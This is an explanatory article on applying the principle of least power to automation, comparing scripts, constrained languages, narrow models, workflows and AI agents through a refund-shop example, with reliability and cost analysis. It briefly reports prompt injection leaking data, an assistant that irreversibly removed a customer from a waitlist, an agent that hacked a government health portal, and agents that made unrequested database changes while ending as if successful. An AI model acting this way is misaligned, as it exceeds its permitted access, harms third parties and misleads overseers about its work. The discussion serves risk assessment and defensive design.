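# Choosing the Least Capable Mechanism That Does the Job: Scripts, Narrow Models and Constrained Languages in Place of AI Agents

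## The least-power principle and the mechanisms it ranks

The principle of least power is a rule of thumb in computing that one should use the least powerful tool that can do the job. It began as advice about choosing languages for publishing on the web. Security engineers and AI developers now give related advice about automation, where the options range from a few lines of ordinary code to an AI system that plans its own work. More powerful options can handle more cases, but they are harder to check beforehand and can do more harm when they fail.

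Suppose an online shop refunds unopened goods within 30 days and leaves all other refund requests to a clerk's judgement. A mechanism here means whatever carries out the task, and at least five kinds could take over some of the clerk's work.

The simplest mechanism is a fixed script, which is code that a programmer writes in advance. It runs the same steps for the same input and calls no AI model. The customer enters an order number on a form and ticks "unopened". The script looks up the order, compares the date with the policy, and either pays the refund or passes the request to a clerk. It cannot interpret a complaint written as a paragraph.

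The shop might instead let its managers write refund rules in a constrained language. Such a language can express only a limited set of actions, so software can check what a program may do before it runs. Rules in the shop's language might test an order's age, price and category, then pay the refund, refuse it, or hand the request to a clerk. The language would have no loops and no commands for sending email or opening files.

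A narrow model is trained to do one task and has a limited set of outputs. The shop trains one on old requests that clerks have labelled, and it sorts each new message into "damaged", "late", "changed mind" or "other". It will mislabel some messages, but it can only return one of those four labels and cannot write a reply.

In a workflow, code fixes the sequence of steps and calls a language model only at set points. The code fetches the customer's order, has the model extract the reason from the customer's message, applies the policy, has the model draft a reply, and sends it.

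An agent is a system in which the language model chooses its own next steps and tools. The shop gives the model the customer's message and some tools (order lookup, parcel tracking, payment, email) but doesn't specify the steps in advance. The model may find that the parcel is stuck in a depot and offer a replacement, or it may ask for a photograph.

These mechanisms differ in coverage, the share of real cases each can handle without passing them on. If the script settles 70 requests in 100 and clerks get the other 30, its coverage is 70 per cent. People are tempted to move from the script to an agent mostly because of those 30 requests.

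### The Rule of Least Power

The standard statement of the principle is *The Rule of Least Power* (Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn, 2006), a short document from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the body that sets web standards. Under the rule, people who put information, constraints or programs on the Web should use the least powerful language suitable for the purpose. The document was adapted from an older design note by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the Web, and the W3C's Technical Architecture Group approved it in February 2006.

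Power here means the range of things a language can express. The least powerful languages, such as HTML, the markup of web pages, are purely descriptive. Languages with a little logic rank higher, such as access control lists and regular expressions (patterns for matching text), followed by near-complete programming languages such as some versions of the database language SQL. Java, JavaScript and C rank highest. They are Turing-complete, which means they can express any computation a computer can perform.

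Their main example is weather data. If a publisher puts the readings on the Web in RDF, a W3C format for plain statements of fact, any visitor can retrieve them as a table, average them, plot them or combine them with other data. Another publisher might put the same readings in a Java applet, a small program that the browser downloads and runs. The applet may look better, but a search engine cannot determine what the readings are, or even that they concern the weather, and in general the only way to find out what an applet means is to run it. The example supports the document's central claim that people can do more with data when it is published in a less powerful language.

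The main argument is reuse by strangers, which may not matter much to a shop that automates its refunds. Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn also mention an argument more relevant to the shop, that less powerful languages are usually easier to secure. A bug-free regular-expression processor lacks many of the security holes of a general C++ runtime, and any holes in a simple language are easier to find.

A restricted format helps only if the program that reads it enforces the restriction, though. A reader's comment on Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn's draft, *The Principle of Least Power* (2006), describes how this failed with JSON, a subset of JavaScript that can express only data. Some websites read incoming JSON by passing it to JavaScript's "eval" command, which executes whatever it receives, so a sender could replace the expected data with a program and the site would run it.

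### Why a weaker language allows more checking

The argument rests on two results in mathematics. The first is Alan Turing's 1936 proof that the halting problem has no general solution. Suppose a checker could always correctly predict whether any given program would eventually stop on any given input. One could then write a contrary program that takes a program's text and uses the checker to predict whether that program stops when given its own text as input. The contrary program runs forever if the prediction is "stops" and stops if the prediction is "runs forever". When it is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker is wrong in this case, so no such checker can exist.

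The second result, Rice's theorem of 1953, extends the first from stopping to nearly everything else. Take any question about what a program does, as opposed to how its text looks, and suppose that the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. No checker can answer that question correctly for every program. The refund shop would like to know, for instance, whether a program ever pays out more than $100. Take an arbitrary program that has nothing to do with refunds, and write a new one that first runs it and then pays $101. The new program overpays exactly when the old one finishes, so a perfect overpayment checker would also solve the halting problem. (Real computers have finite memory and so escape the theorem strictly speaking, but the number of states to search is far too large for this to help.)

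The managers' rule language avoids the problem in a more useful way. It has no loops, so every program in it stops. For example, a set of rules might test whether the order is under 30 days old, whether the goods are unopened and whether the price is below $100. These three yes-or-no conditions give eight possible cases. Software can try all eight and show the managers every one that leads to payment before the rules go live. Twenty conditions give about a million cases, which a computer can still check easily.

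These theorems rule out a checker that works on every program in a powerful language, but many individual programs in such languages are easy to understand. Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn give the example of a program that prints "2+2". Similarly, a fixed forty-line script can be safe to read and approve even if it is written in Python, which is Turing-complete. An imperfect checker can also be useful if it rejects every program it cannot prove safe, even though this means rejecting some good ones. Restricting the language helps most when there will be many programs, or when the person approving them does not trust whoever writes them. A deployer whose programs come from a language model is in this position, and researchers have built restricted languages for agents for this reason.

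Expressive power is also not the only thing that makes a program hard to analyse. Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn note that Haskell, a language built around mathematical functions, can express exactly as much as Java, yet programs in it may still be easier to analyse. A small range of outputs limits the damage a model can do, but it doesn't make individual decisions predictable. The narrow model has four outputs, so anyone can list everything it might do, and a shop can work out how bad the worst mistake would be. But the model's behaviour comes from millions of trained numbers that nobody can read as rules, so the shop cannot say in advance which messages will cause that mistake.

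### Expressive power, authority and autonomy

"Least capable" can mean having the least expressive power, the least authority or the least autonomy, and much of the confusion about the principle comes from failing to distinguish them. Expressive power is the range of behaviour that a language or mechanism can produce. Authority is what a mechanism may read, change or spend. Autonomy is how much a mechanism decides without a person or fixed code deciding for it.

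The W3C's rule deals only with expressive power. In an early comment on the same list as the one about JSON, Jon Hanna pointed out that browsers give JavaScript access to browser features, and sometimes operating system features, that they do not give to XSLT, a language for transforming documents. Hanna wrote that this access makes JavaScript more powerful "for good and ill", but is not a property of the language. Mendelsohn was inclined to leave the point out of the document.

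Long before the least-power principle, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) set out a rule for authority in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Their rule of least privilege holds that every program and every user should operate with the fewest privileges the job requires. This limits damage, because an accident or an attack can reach only as far as the permissions of whatever went wrong. Saltzer and Schroeder define a permission as a particular form of allowed access, such as reading or writing, and a principal as the entity that holds permissions and is therefore the unit of accountability. In the shop, a refund mechanism should be its own principal, with permission to read orders and pay refunds up to a limit, rather than using the head of finance's login.

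The comparable term for autonomy, "least agency", is recent and accompanies the first list of security risks for AI agents from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks. OWASP released the list on 9 December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, tied its entries to incidents that had already happened. In one, hidden text caused an office assistant to leak data through prompt injection, in which a model wrongly treats text as an instruction. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) describes least agency as granting agents only the minimum autonomy that safe, bounded tasks require. Under the same principle, OWASP advises against deploying an agent for a task that does not need one. OWASP uses least agency alongside the older term, least privilege, and recommends both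 against the misuse of tools, as Resilient Cyber's *owasp top 10 for agentic applications* notes.

A mechanism can be low on one of the three and high on another. Suppose the shop has a ten-line script that pays each refund listed in a spreadsheet, using an administrator's key to the payment system. The script decides nothing and can do only one thing. But if a clerk pastes the order numbers into the column for amounts, it pays order 48213 a refund of $48,213. An agent with permission to read orders and draft replies, but not to pay or send anything, is far more capable in the ordinary sense and could not have made that mistake.

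| Arrangement | Expressive power | Authority | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script that pays from a spreadsheet with an administrator's key | Low | High | None |
| Narrow model whose "damaged" label triggers a payment of up to $50, with no review | Low | Low | High, on one question |
| Agent that reads orders and drafts replies for a clerk to send | High | Low | High in how it works, none over what goes out |
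| Agent that pays and emails customers without review | High | High | High |

The autonomy scale extends further than it did a year ago. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) is a guide to agents that run indefinitely, over many sessions, and decide both how and when to act. Such an agent can start work without anyone sending it a refund request.

So the ranking from script to agent orders mechanisms by expressive power and, less exactly, by autonomy. It does not show how much authority a mechanism has, because the deployer sets that separately for each one and can set it badly for any of them.

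### Objections to the rule

In 2012 Roger Costello paraphrased the rule on a W3C mailing list as an instruction to choose the least powerful suitable way to implement anything. Mendelsohn (2012), who co-wrote the rule, replied that this was "way too strong". The rule concerned publishing on the Web, and it asked people to weigh a drawback of using more powerful languages. In Mendelsohn's example, search engines have a decent chance of extracting prices from a price list in HTML, but few will manage it if the page is empty until a JavaScript program builds the list. He gave this as a reason to think before using JavaScript and said explicitly that he did not mean a ban.

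The W3C's authority therefore doesn't extend to refunds, and the arguments have to be judged on their merits. The argument from reuse is weaker here because a refund mechanism has few outside readers, although an auditor or the next programmer is a reader of a kind. The argument from analysis is just as strong, because the limits on checking programs also apply outside the Web.

Another complaint is that the rule is too easy to misapply. On the Technical Architecture Group's mailing list in March 2006, Len Bullard argued that a principle that is easy to misapply may be badly formulated, or may fit only an uncommon situation, and so has a weak claim to be a general principle. To Bullard it looked more like good manners in communication, which the philosopher Paul Grice had already covered in his maxims for conversation. Halpin (2006) defended the rule, arguing that nobody knows what later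 readers will need on an open system like the Web, so it is best to reveal as much as possible up front and to prefer languages whose properties are known in advance. Hayes (2006) accepted the aim but doubted the wording, objecting that nobody had made clear what "up front" meant and that the degree of computability did not seem the right way to express it.

Bullard and Hayes had a point. The rule depends heavily on the word "suitable" but supplies no test for it. A shop could call its script suitable because it never makes a wrong payment, and ignore the 30 customers in 100 who wait for a clerk. The narrow model supports Hayes's doubt, since its place on a scale of computability reveals little about how predictable its decisions are. The rule becomes usable for automation once the deployer states which of the three quantities is at issue and measures coverage on real cases.

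Bill de hOra raised a more practical worry while the document was still in draft. He wondered whether the principle applied to anything, because designers so often start with a deliberately weak language and then have to add power to it. The shop's rule language could easily grow this way, gaining an exception for gift cards, then a date calculation, then a small loop for orders with several parcels, until it is a programming language that nobody designed. Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn responded by adding a paragraph that acknowledges that a language must be strong enough for the problem and that clumsy efforts to patch around a weak one create complexity of their own. The concession is fair, but it doesn't remove the difficulty, because the designer still has to guess at the start how the task will grow.

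The last objection is that people do not follow the rule. Atwood's *The Principle of Least Power* proposed a half-joking corollary that any application that can be written in JavaScript eventually will be. The prediction came without figures, but the Web did move that way. In 2006 Mendelsohn described building a static page entirely in JavaScript as a contrived example, something few people were tempted to do. It is now an ordinary way to make a website. Its popularity does not show that the practice has no drawbacks. The publisher gets the richer page, while the drawbacks fall largely on whoever later wants to read the page by machine. A rule that requires one party to give something up for the benefit of others will often be broken.

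### Workflows and agents in Anthropic's guidance

The distinction between workflows and agents comes from Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024), whose terms many developers adopted. Workflows run language models and tools through "predefined code paths", while in agents the models direct their own processes and use of tools. In a blog note of the same title, Willison welcomed these definitions because most people who used the word "agent" assumed that everyone else shared their definition.

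Along with the definitions, Anthropic gave developers advice close to the least-power principle. They should find the simplest solution possible, which might mean building neither a workflow nor an agent, and add complexity only when it demonstrably improved results. Workflows suited well-defined tasks, while agents suited open-ended problems where nobody could predict the number of steps. Agents also brought higher costs and errors that could compound from one step to the next. Anthropic used refunds as an example for both. It listed refund requests among the messages a workflow could sort and route separately, and later in the same post described customer support, including refunds, as a natural fit for agents.

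According to a software blogger who checked Anthropic's pages (Ganglani, 2026, *Anthropic Agents vs Workflows*), that post now carries an editor's note that much of the tooling it describes has changed, with a pointer to a newer product, Claude Managed Agents. In *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, which describes that product, Anthropic treats an agent as something a developer configures by choosing a model and tools, writing a prompt and setting guardrails.

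The advice on what to try first has changed as well. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (March 2026) tells developers to give the whole job to a single agent first, with the steps written into its prompt, and to split it into a workflow only if the agent cannot handle it reliably. ("Workflow" here means several agents on a set path, a looser sense than in 2024.) Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026) goes further. Companies often propose a design with a classifier to detect what the customer wants, a fixed pipeline of reasoning steps, separate branches for recommendations and a coordinating system on top. Anthropic reports that the usual feedback is that the model can now manage without most of these parts, and that a single clear prompt, four or five thin data tools and firm limits on outputs would be enough for most requests.

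In late November 2026, many online videos announced that Anthropic had given up on agents. Ganglani (2026), in *Anthropic Moving Away From AI Agents?*, traced the claim to *Don't Build Agents, Build Skills Instead*, a conference talk by two Anthropic engineers, Barry Zhang and Mahesh Murag. A skill is a package of instructions, scripts and other resources that an agent loads only when a task needs it. The speakers argued against building a new general-purpose agent for every problem, and for building narrow skills with hard checks outside the model. Their approach still uses an agent to load the skills.

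In 2024 the "simplest" option was the one that left the model fewer decisions, but in 2026 it means the one with fewer parts, and a single agent can have fewer parts than a workflow while deciding much more. Anthropic's reasons are quality, cost and speed. In its comparisons across several business deployments, one agent with skills frequently did better than a set of specialised subagents, often for less money and with less delay. This evidence comes from a company that sells the models and draws on its own customers, and it concerns how well agents perform, not how far anyone can check them beforehand. Anthropic's white paper for businesses, *Building Effective AI Agents*, still recommends sequential workflows for compliance checks and approval chains, where a clear audit trail matters, and advises against a single agent where the first answer has to be right every time.

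OWASP and Anthropic recommend different starting points for the refund shop. Under OWASP's principle of least agency, the shop starts with the least autonomy that could work and adds more when cases go unhandled. Under Anthropic's current advice, it starts with one agent and adds structure when the agent proves unreliable. The second route is probably quicker to build, but testing reveals an unreliable agent only if the tests include the messages that cause trouble, and some people who write to a refund desk have a reason to send messages the shop did not anticipate.

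## Deciding whether the job needs a model at all

The refund shop can settle much of the disagreement between OWASP and Anthropic from its own records, because a few thousand old requests are enough to estimate what each mechanism would have cost. The shop first writes down the job and what counts as done, lists the inputs that really occur, and estimates what a failure would cost. It then tests every mechanism on the same past cases before choosing one.

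### What governments advise

Government security agencies have begun to ask for a comparison of this kind. In December 2025, CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, the lead cyber security agencies for the American and Australian governments, published guidance with agencies from five other countries. It is for operators of operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as dams and water works. The agencies advise operators to consider whether an established capability already meets their needs before pursuing a new and more complex AI system. They point out that AI usually makes the whole system more complex, gives attackers more targets, and makes faults harder to diagnose.

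They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants, where safety means physical safety, because a model can invent a plausible but false reading and an operator may act on it. They do not object to learned models in general. Small predictive models already run close to the machinery, for instance to spot odd sensor readings, while language models are typically used in the business offices on exported data. They also advise operators to set thresholds at which a plant goes back to its non-AI systems.

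On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the other Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand). The guidance advises organisations to consider "a full spectrum of solutions for repetitive tasks", including cutting back or dropping processes of little value, because these alternatives may carry less risk than an agent. It recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and putting resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until standards and testing methods mature.

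This advice leaves agents a narrow role. The agencies describe the tasks that agents can automate as repetitive, well-defined and low-risk, but a script usually does repetitive, well-defined tasks best. Agents are more useful for untidy cases, many of which are not low-risk. The agencies also don't explain how to tell when an alternative to an agent is good enough, so an organisation that accepts their advice still needs a way to decide.

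### Describing the job, its inputs and its failures

The description of the job should leave out the tool. In a fictional assessment by CISA and its partners, a company wants 30 days' warning before an industrial generator fails. It aims for 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and requires that false alarms be rare. These are good criteria because anyone can check them afterwards. But the stated goal is to implement an "AI-powered" solution, so the company never considers replacing parts on a fixed schedule or setting an alarm on a vibration sensor. The only risk it lists is replacing equipment too early, and it omits the risk of a missed failure, which would probably cost more.

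The shop might describe the job as bringing every request, within two days, to a correct payment, a correct refusal or a question to the customer, with the outcome shown in the order record. "Correct" could mean whatever two experienced clerks, working separately, would both decide under the policy. Writing this description sometimes shows that part of the job can be removed. If a third of the messages only ask about the status of a refund, a page showing that status will answer them.

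Whether a task is done should be judged by the records rather than the agent's reply. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built 507 simulated business tasks, including refunds, and compared the database at the end of each run with the state it should have reached. In 81% of the failed runs, the agent had used a tool that changes data and then ended the conversation normally. Someone who read only the replies and the list of tool calls would have taken most of these failures for successes. In 43% of the failed runs, the database contained a change that the task did not call for.

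The list of inputs should come from the records too. Staff who work from memory tend to recall the strangest requests, which makes an agent look more necessary than it is. A better list would include every request from an ordinary month and from the weeks after Christmas. The shop can also change its inputs. If it adds a tick box for "unopened", a model doesn't have to work this out from the customer's message, although some customers will tick the box wrongly. The shop needs to add prompt injections to the list by hand, because old records contain few of them. Nobody had a reason to hide instructions for a model in a message that a clerk would read.

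Estimating the cost of failure means listing the ways a case can go wrong and what each would cost, including the staff time to put it right. If the shop pays a refund it doesn't owe, it loses roughly the price of the goods. If it refuses one it does owe, it may lose a customer. Some failures also harm people outside the transaction. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant booked further ahead than the gym's rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, and it could not undo the removal. An estimate that considered only the risk of a missed class would have left out the harm to that customer.

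### Measuring every mechanism on the same cases

The shop now runs each mechanism on the same sample and records its coverage and its errors, including the cases that a script's rules get wrong (a later section covers those). Whoever writes the script should not see the test cases beforehand. The shop should also have someone recheck a sample of the clerks' old decisions, because those decisions serve as the answer key and some will be wrong. The recheck also measures the clerks' error rate, which goes into the calculation.

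A script is easier to replay on old cases than an agent, which may ask the customer something that the clerk never asked and the records don't answer. Li and colleagues had a second language model play the customer, with a fixed set of facts to disclose. Two AI judges flagged 6.3% of 19,390 simulated replies for inventing or contradicting something that mattered, though human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of those flags. The simulated customers were also more cooperative than real ones, and did not misremember details, change their minds or lose patience.

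#### Errors over many steps

Anthropic's warning about compounding errors follows from simple arithmetic. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and the steps are independent, a job of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, a twenty-step job succeeds about 82% of the time and a fifty-step job about 61%. For a twenty-step job to succeed 99% of the time, each step has to succeed about 99.95% of the time.

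Real agents can do better or worse than this formula predicts. An agent can notice that a step has failed and try again, which the formula ignores. It can also carry on from a false belief, so that one early mistake spoils several later steps. Li and colleagues found that in about 80% of failures, averaged across models, the agent had met a tool error, an unmet precondition or a lookup that found nothing, and had not recovered. They classified failures by what was visible in the logs, which does not prove that the unrecovered problem caused the failure. Still, a fairly clear remedy is to use ordinary code for every step it can handle, such as checking the date on an order, because each such step gives the model one fewer chance to go wrong.

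#### How often agents repeat a success

An agent may decide the same case differently each time, so one test run per case is too few. Researchers report both the share of attempts that succeed and the chance that several attempts at the same task all succeed, and these two figures can differ widely.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task of two benchmarks, one of general research tasks and one of customer service. They turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' output where possible. Their consistency score for a task with success rate *p* is (2*p* − 1)², so a task the agent always passes or always fails scores 1, and a task it passes three times out of five scores 0.04. Every model had low consistency scores, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Across models released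 in the 24 months to mid-2026, accuracy rose considerably but overall reliability improved only slightly. In the customer service tests, the most common rule violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

The tests by Li and colleagues are larger, with 20 attempts at each of the 507 tasks, and they include some newer models.

| Model | Successful attempts | Tasks passed all 20 times | Tasks passed sometimes | Tasks never passed |
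|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 | 358 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average, but deploying them would be very different. Astra mostly either succeeds every time on a given task or fails every time. A shop that found out which kinds of request Astra always gets right could give it those and handle the rest another way. Kimi-K3 succeeds at least once on nearly every task but succeeds every time on relatively few, so somebody would have to check most of its work.

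Astra also repeats its successes far more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, despite a lower average. *CUA-SWE* (2026), a test of software work done through a graphical interface, found the same pattern on tasks involving games. Astra solved ten of them (34.5%) on all three attempts, while Sol solved one (3.4%). Astra had solved eleven on its first attempt, so it repeated almost all of those successes. This suggests that consistency has begun to improve faster than Rabanser and colleagues found, at least in one company's models. The improvement is uneven, though. In one setting of *Bank-World* (2026), a set of 25 banking tasks with eight attempts each, the Opus model passed six tasks every time and failed eight every time. The Grok model passed one task every time, and there was no task that the Gemini model passed every time.

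A business rarely gets the identical case twice, so whether an agent can handle every case of a given type matters more than whether it can repeat the same one. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested agents on ten different instances of each type of task. An agent that succeeded on 78.7% of instances handled all ten for only 40.6% of the types. If its failures had been spread evenly across types, the second figure would have been about 9%, so here too they were concentrated in certain types. The drop from 78.7% to 40.6% is therefore a less serious problem than it looks if the deployer finds out in advance which types those are.

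### Choosing by expected cost

The figures in this example are invented. The shop gets 10,000 requests a month. A script handles 70% of them and gets 0.1% of those wrong. Staff handle the other 3,000 at $4 each and make no mistakes. An agent costs $0.20 per request and gets 1.5% of all requests wrong, including 4% of the 3,000 that the script cannot handle. Every error costs *L* dollars.

With the script and staff, the shop pays 3,000 × $4 = $12,000 for labour and the script makes 7 errors, so the monthly cost is 12,000 + 7*L*. If the agent handles every case, it costs $2,000 to run and makes 150 errors, so the monthly cost is 2,000 + 150*L*. If the script keeps its 7,000 cases and the agent takes the other 3,000, the agent costs $600 to run. The script makes 7 errors and the agent makes 120, so the monthly cost is 600 + 127*L*.

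| Loss per error | Script plus staff | Agent alone | Script plus agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $12,140 | $5,000 | $3,140 |
| $95 | $12,665 | $16,250 | $12,665 |
| $500 | $15,500 | $77,000 | $64,100 |

Script plus agent is cheapest when an error costs less than $95, and script plus staff is cheapest above that. The agent alone is never cheapest, because the script costs less and makes fewer mistakes on the easy cases. Measuring how many fewer requires comparing the two on the same cases. The agent's error rate of 1.5% against the script's 0.1% suggests fifteen times as many errors, but most of the agent's errors come from cases that the script never attempted. On the 7,000 cases that both can handle, the agent makes about four times as many errors as the script (30 against 7).

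The example leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the script, and that cost is some reason to prefer fewer parts, as Anthropic does. Adding the script to the agent saves 1,400 + 23*L* dollars a month, or $1,860 if each error costs $20. If the refund policy changes so often that keeping the script up to date costs more than that, the agent alone is the better choice.

The break-even loss per error is the saving per case divided by the difference in error rates. On each hard case, the agent saves $3.80 compared with a clerk and adds a 4% chance of an error, so the threshold is $3.80 / 0.04 = $95. The threshold doesn't depend on what share of cases the script handles, so the shop can apply it case by case. If a wrong refund costs about the price of the goods, the agent might handle the hard cases under $95 and clerks the more expensive ones, as long as the agent's error rate is similar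 for both.

The threshold is sensitive to the error rates. Staff make mistakes too, and if clerks got 1% of the hard cases wrong, the break-even would rise to about $127. If they got 4% wrong, the agent would be cheaper at any loss. But an agent that erred on only 4% of hard cases would be much better than those researchers have tested. Claude Opus 5 failed 19% of attempts at the retail tasks set by Li and colleagues, and at that rate the break-even falls to about $20. The shop should not assume the 19% applies to its own agent, because those tasks are not a sample of ordinary refund requests and some of the failures would be cheap to correct. It has to measure its agent's error rate itself, and do so again whenever it changes the model.

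### When rare losses decide

*L* is an average, and it can depend almost entirely on errors too rare to appear in any test. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 agent errors cost $20 and the other costs $100,000, perhaps because the agent sends the customer list to a stranger. The average loss is then about $120, which is above the break-even, so the shop should keep its clerks. If the shop had seen only the ordinary errors, it would have put *L* at $20 and expected the agent to save it $9,000 a month.

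A test on 1,000 old requests would probably miss the expensive error. The agent would meet about 300 hard cases and make about 12 errors on them, so the chance of seeing the expensive one is about 1%. In live use, with 120 such errors a month, the expensive one would occur roughly once every eight months. Even if a test of 1,000 cases produces no severe failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 (at 95% confidence), which is 30 a month for this shop.

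Some of the most serious failures are ones nobody had listed as possible. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent working on a health research task hacked into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics and reached both public and non-public files (Health Tech World, *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal*, 2026; Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). The prime minister said that, as far as anyone knew at the time, the agent had not reached personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). But OpenAI took months to disclose the breach, and officials were furious.

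Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would look respectable on average. They treat severe harm as a hard limit that good results elsewhere cannot offset. They suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a pilot to real work, with higher minimums for more autonomous agents. By their reasoning, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work but unacceptable on its own.

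The shop can likewise limit the agent's authority before it compares costs. If the payment system blocks any refund above $95 and the agent can read only the order it is handling, the $100,000 error becomes much harder to make. The shop also needs to cap the total refunded, because a thousand wrong refunds of $90 come to almost as much. The Five Eyes agencies recommend that a person approve actions in advance where a mistake would be expensive, and that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions those are. The staff time for approval is part of the agent's cost per case. If a clerk's check costs $3, the agent saves only $0.80 on each hard case, and the check has to catch most of the agent's errors to be worthwhile. If the shop can neither cap the worst loss nor afford the checks, it should leave the hard cases with its clerks, because an average cost per error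 is no longer a safe guide.

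## Replacing an agent's repeated work with a fixed script

The refund shop can change mechanisms over time. If an agent handles the hard requests for a few months, many will turn out to be alike, such as complaints about a parcel stuck in a depot, and the agent's logs will record how it dealt with each one. The shop can then use those logs to write a script for stuck parcels and keep the agent for everything else.

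*Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes how the networking group at Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, converts an agent's successful repairs into scripts. *From Reactive to Autonomous* (Malik, 2026) reports that the network had more than 12 million devices and about 3,000 incidents a day (faults that someone has to diagnose and repair) when the group began to automate more of this work. Without a script, an agent that has repaired the same fault a hundred times still has to work out the repair the next time, and Microsoft pays for the model's reasoning again.

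### How a successful run becomes a script

Malik distinguishes three types of run. The hybrid type is what Anthropic calls a workflow. Developers measure and pay for a model's work in tokens, which are fragments of text.

| Type of run | What decides the steps | Reproducibility | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | The model, within set limits; a person approves changes | About 50% | 10,000–50,000 |
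| Hybrid | Code; the model only interprets, classifies or summarises | About 90% | 1,000–5,000 |
| Script | Code alone | 100% | 0 |

A new kind of fault always goes to the agent first. The agent can read whatever it needs from the network, but it needs a person's approval before it changes anything. The platform records the whole run. If the repair worked, software turns the record into a template. The software lists the tool calls in order, finds the conditions that determined which path the agent took, and works out which steps need the results of earlier ones. It also replaces details specific to the incident, such as the device's name, with blanks, and marks the points where a person has to approve.

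In the shop, the agent might look up an order, see from the tracking page that the parcel has been in a depot for nine days, and offer a replacement. In the script, the order number becomes a blank to fill in. The condition for offering a replacement is harder to extract, because one run isn't enough to tell whether the agent would also have offered one after five days. The software needs several runs, including some with delays close to the agent's cutoff.

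The order of the calls can be misleading too, since an agent may do two unrelated things one after the other. In *TraceCompiler*, El Yadouni and Li (2026) therefore treat one call as depending on another only if it uses a value that could not have come from anywhere else. They tested a simple automated version of this rule on logs of travel bookings with 15,775 known dependencies. About 93% of the dependencies it found were real, compared with 58% when they assumed that each call depended on the one just before it.

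They also compiled three runs in which an agent requested money through a payment app. The runs had used 34 calls, about half of them to read documentation, and the compiled version needed 11. To test the method on new cases, El Yadouni and Li built a workflow from each pair of runs and tried it on the third, with some hand-written code to interpret the requests. The workflows passed 15 of 21 checks. All six failures came from one case, in which the recipient was not in the app's friend list. Neither of the other two runs had needed to look in the phone's contacts, so the workflow had no such step and stopped without sending a request. In another task, the logs did not show whether the agent was supposed to add songs to a playlist or remove them, so the compiler did not produce a workflow.

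Once a template has worked repeatedly, Azure's software examines each call to the model. Where the model has always given the same classification, a rule replaces the call. Where its reasoning varied but led to the same outcome, a short prompt for that one decision replaces the open-ended reasoning. These changes produce the hybrid. After more successful runs, rules replace the remaining model calls wherever the output comes from a fixed list or a rule can express the decision, producing a script.

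Malik sets conditions for each promotion, and other users of the method can adjust them. To become a hybrid, a template needs at least 10 successful runs and no safety violations. At least 90% of the runs must have taken the same sequence of actions, no person can have overridden the agent recently, and the hybrid must pass tests that the software generates from the successful runs. To become a script, a hybrid needs at least 50 successful runs with model classifications that were at least 99% consistent. The new rules must cover every variation in the inputs so far and pass all the tests without the model, and a person must review the logic.

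### What the scripts saved

At launch, agents handled essentially every run. Eight months later, scripts handled about 45% of runs, hybrids about 30% and agents about 25%. Over the same period, the agent cost per incident fell by more than 70%, while the number of incidents roughly doubled.

The token ranges are consistent with that saving. At the midpoints, an agent run uses 30,000 tokens, a hybrid run 3,000 and a script none, so the new mix averages 0.25 × 30,000 + 0.30 × 3,000 = 8,400 tokens per run, 72% less than 30,000. This assumes that the remaining agent runs use no more tokens than the average run did at launch. They could well use more, because the simple, repetitive faults are the ones that become scripts. If each remaining agent run used 50,000 tokens, the average would be 13,400 and the saving only 55%. Either the remaining faults are not that much harder, or something else,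 such as cheaper models, also reduced the cost.

At the midpoints, agent runs account for 7,500 of the remaining 8,400 tokens. Turning every hybrid into a script would save only another 900 tokens per run on average, or 3% of the original token use. A deployer in this position might reasonably leave many hybrids as they are, especially where the model handles varied inputs.

Malik does not report the cost of building the scripts, including failed attempts. *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* (Ming, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this for seven simple computer tasks, such as adding a calendar event or posting a comment. Three models tried to turn recorded agent runs into programs, and 9 of 20 attempts failed. With one model, the median failed attempt used more than six times as many tokens as the median successful one, but each attempt was at a different task, so the comparison does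 not show how much of the difference was due to failure. Not counting failed attempts, a working program saved as much as it took to build after about 2 to 16 uses. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a project that built skills for robots, the median successful attempt cost $6.69, but the total cost including failures was $55 per usable skill.

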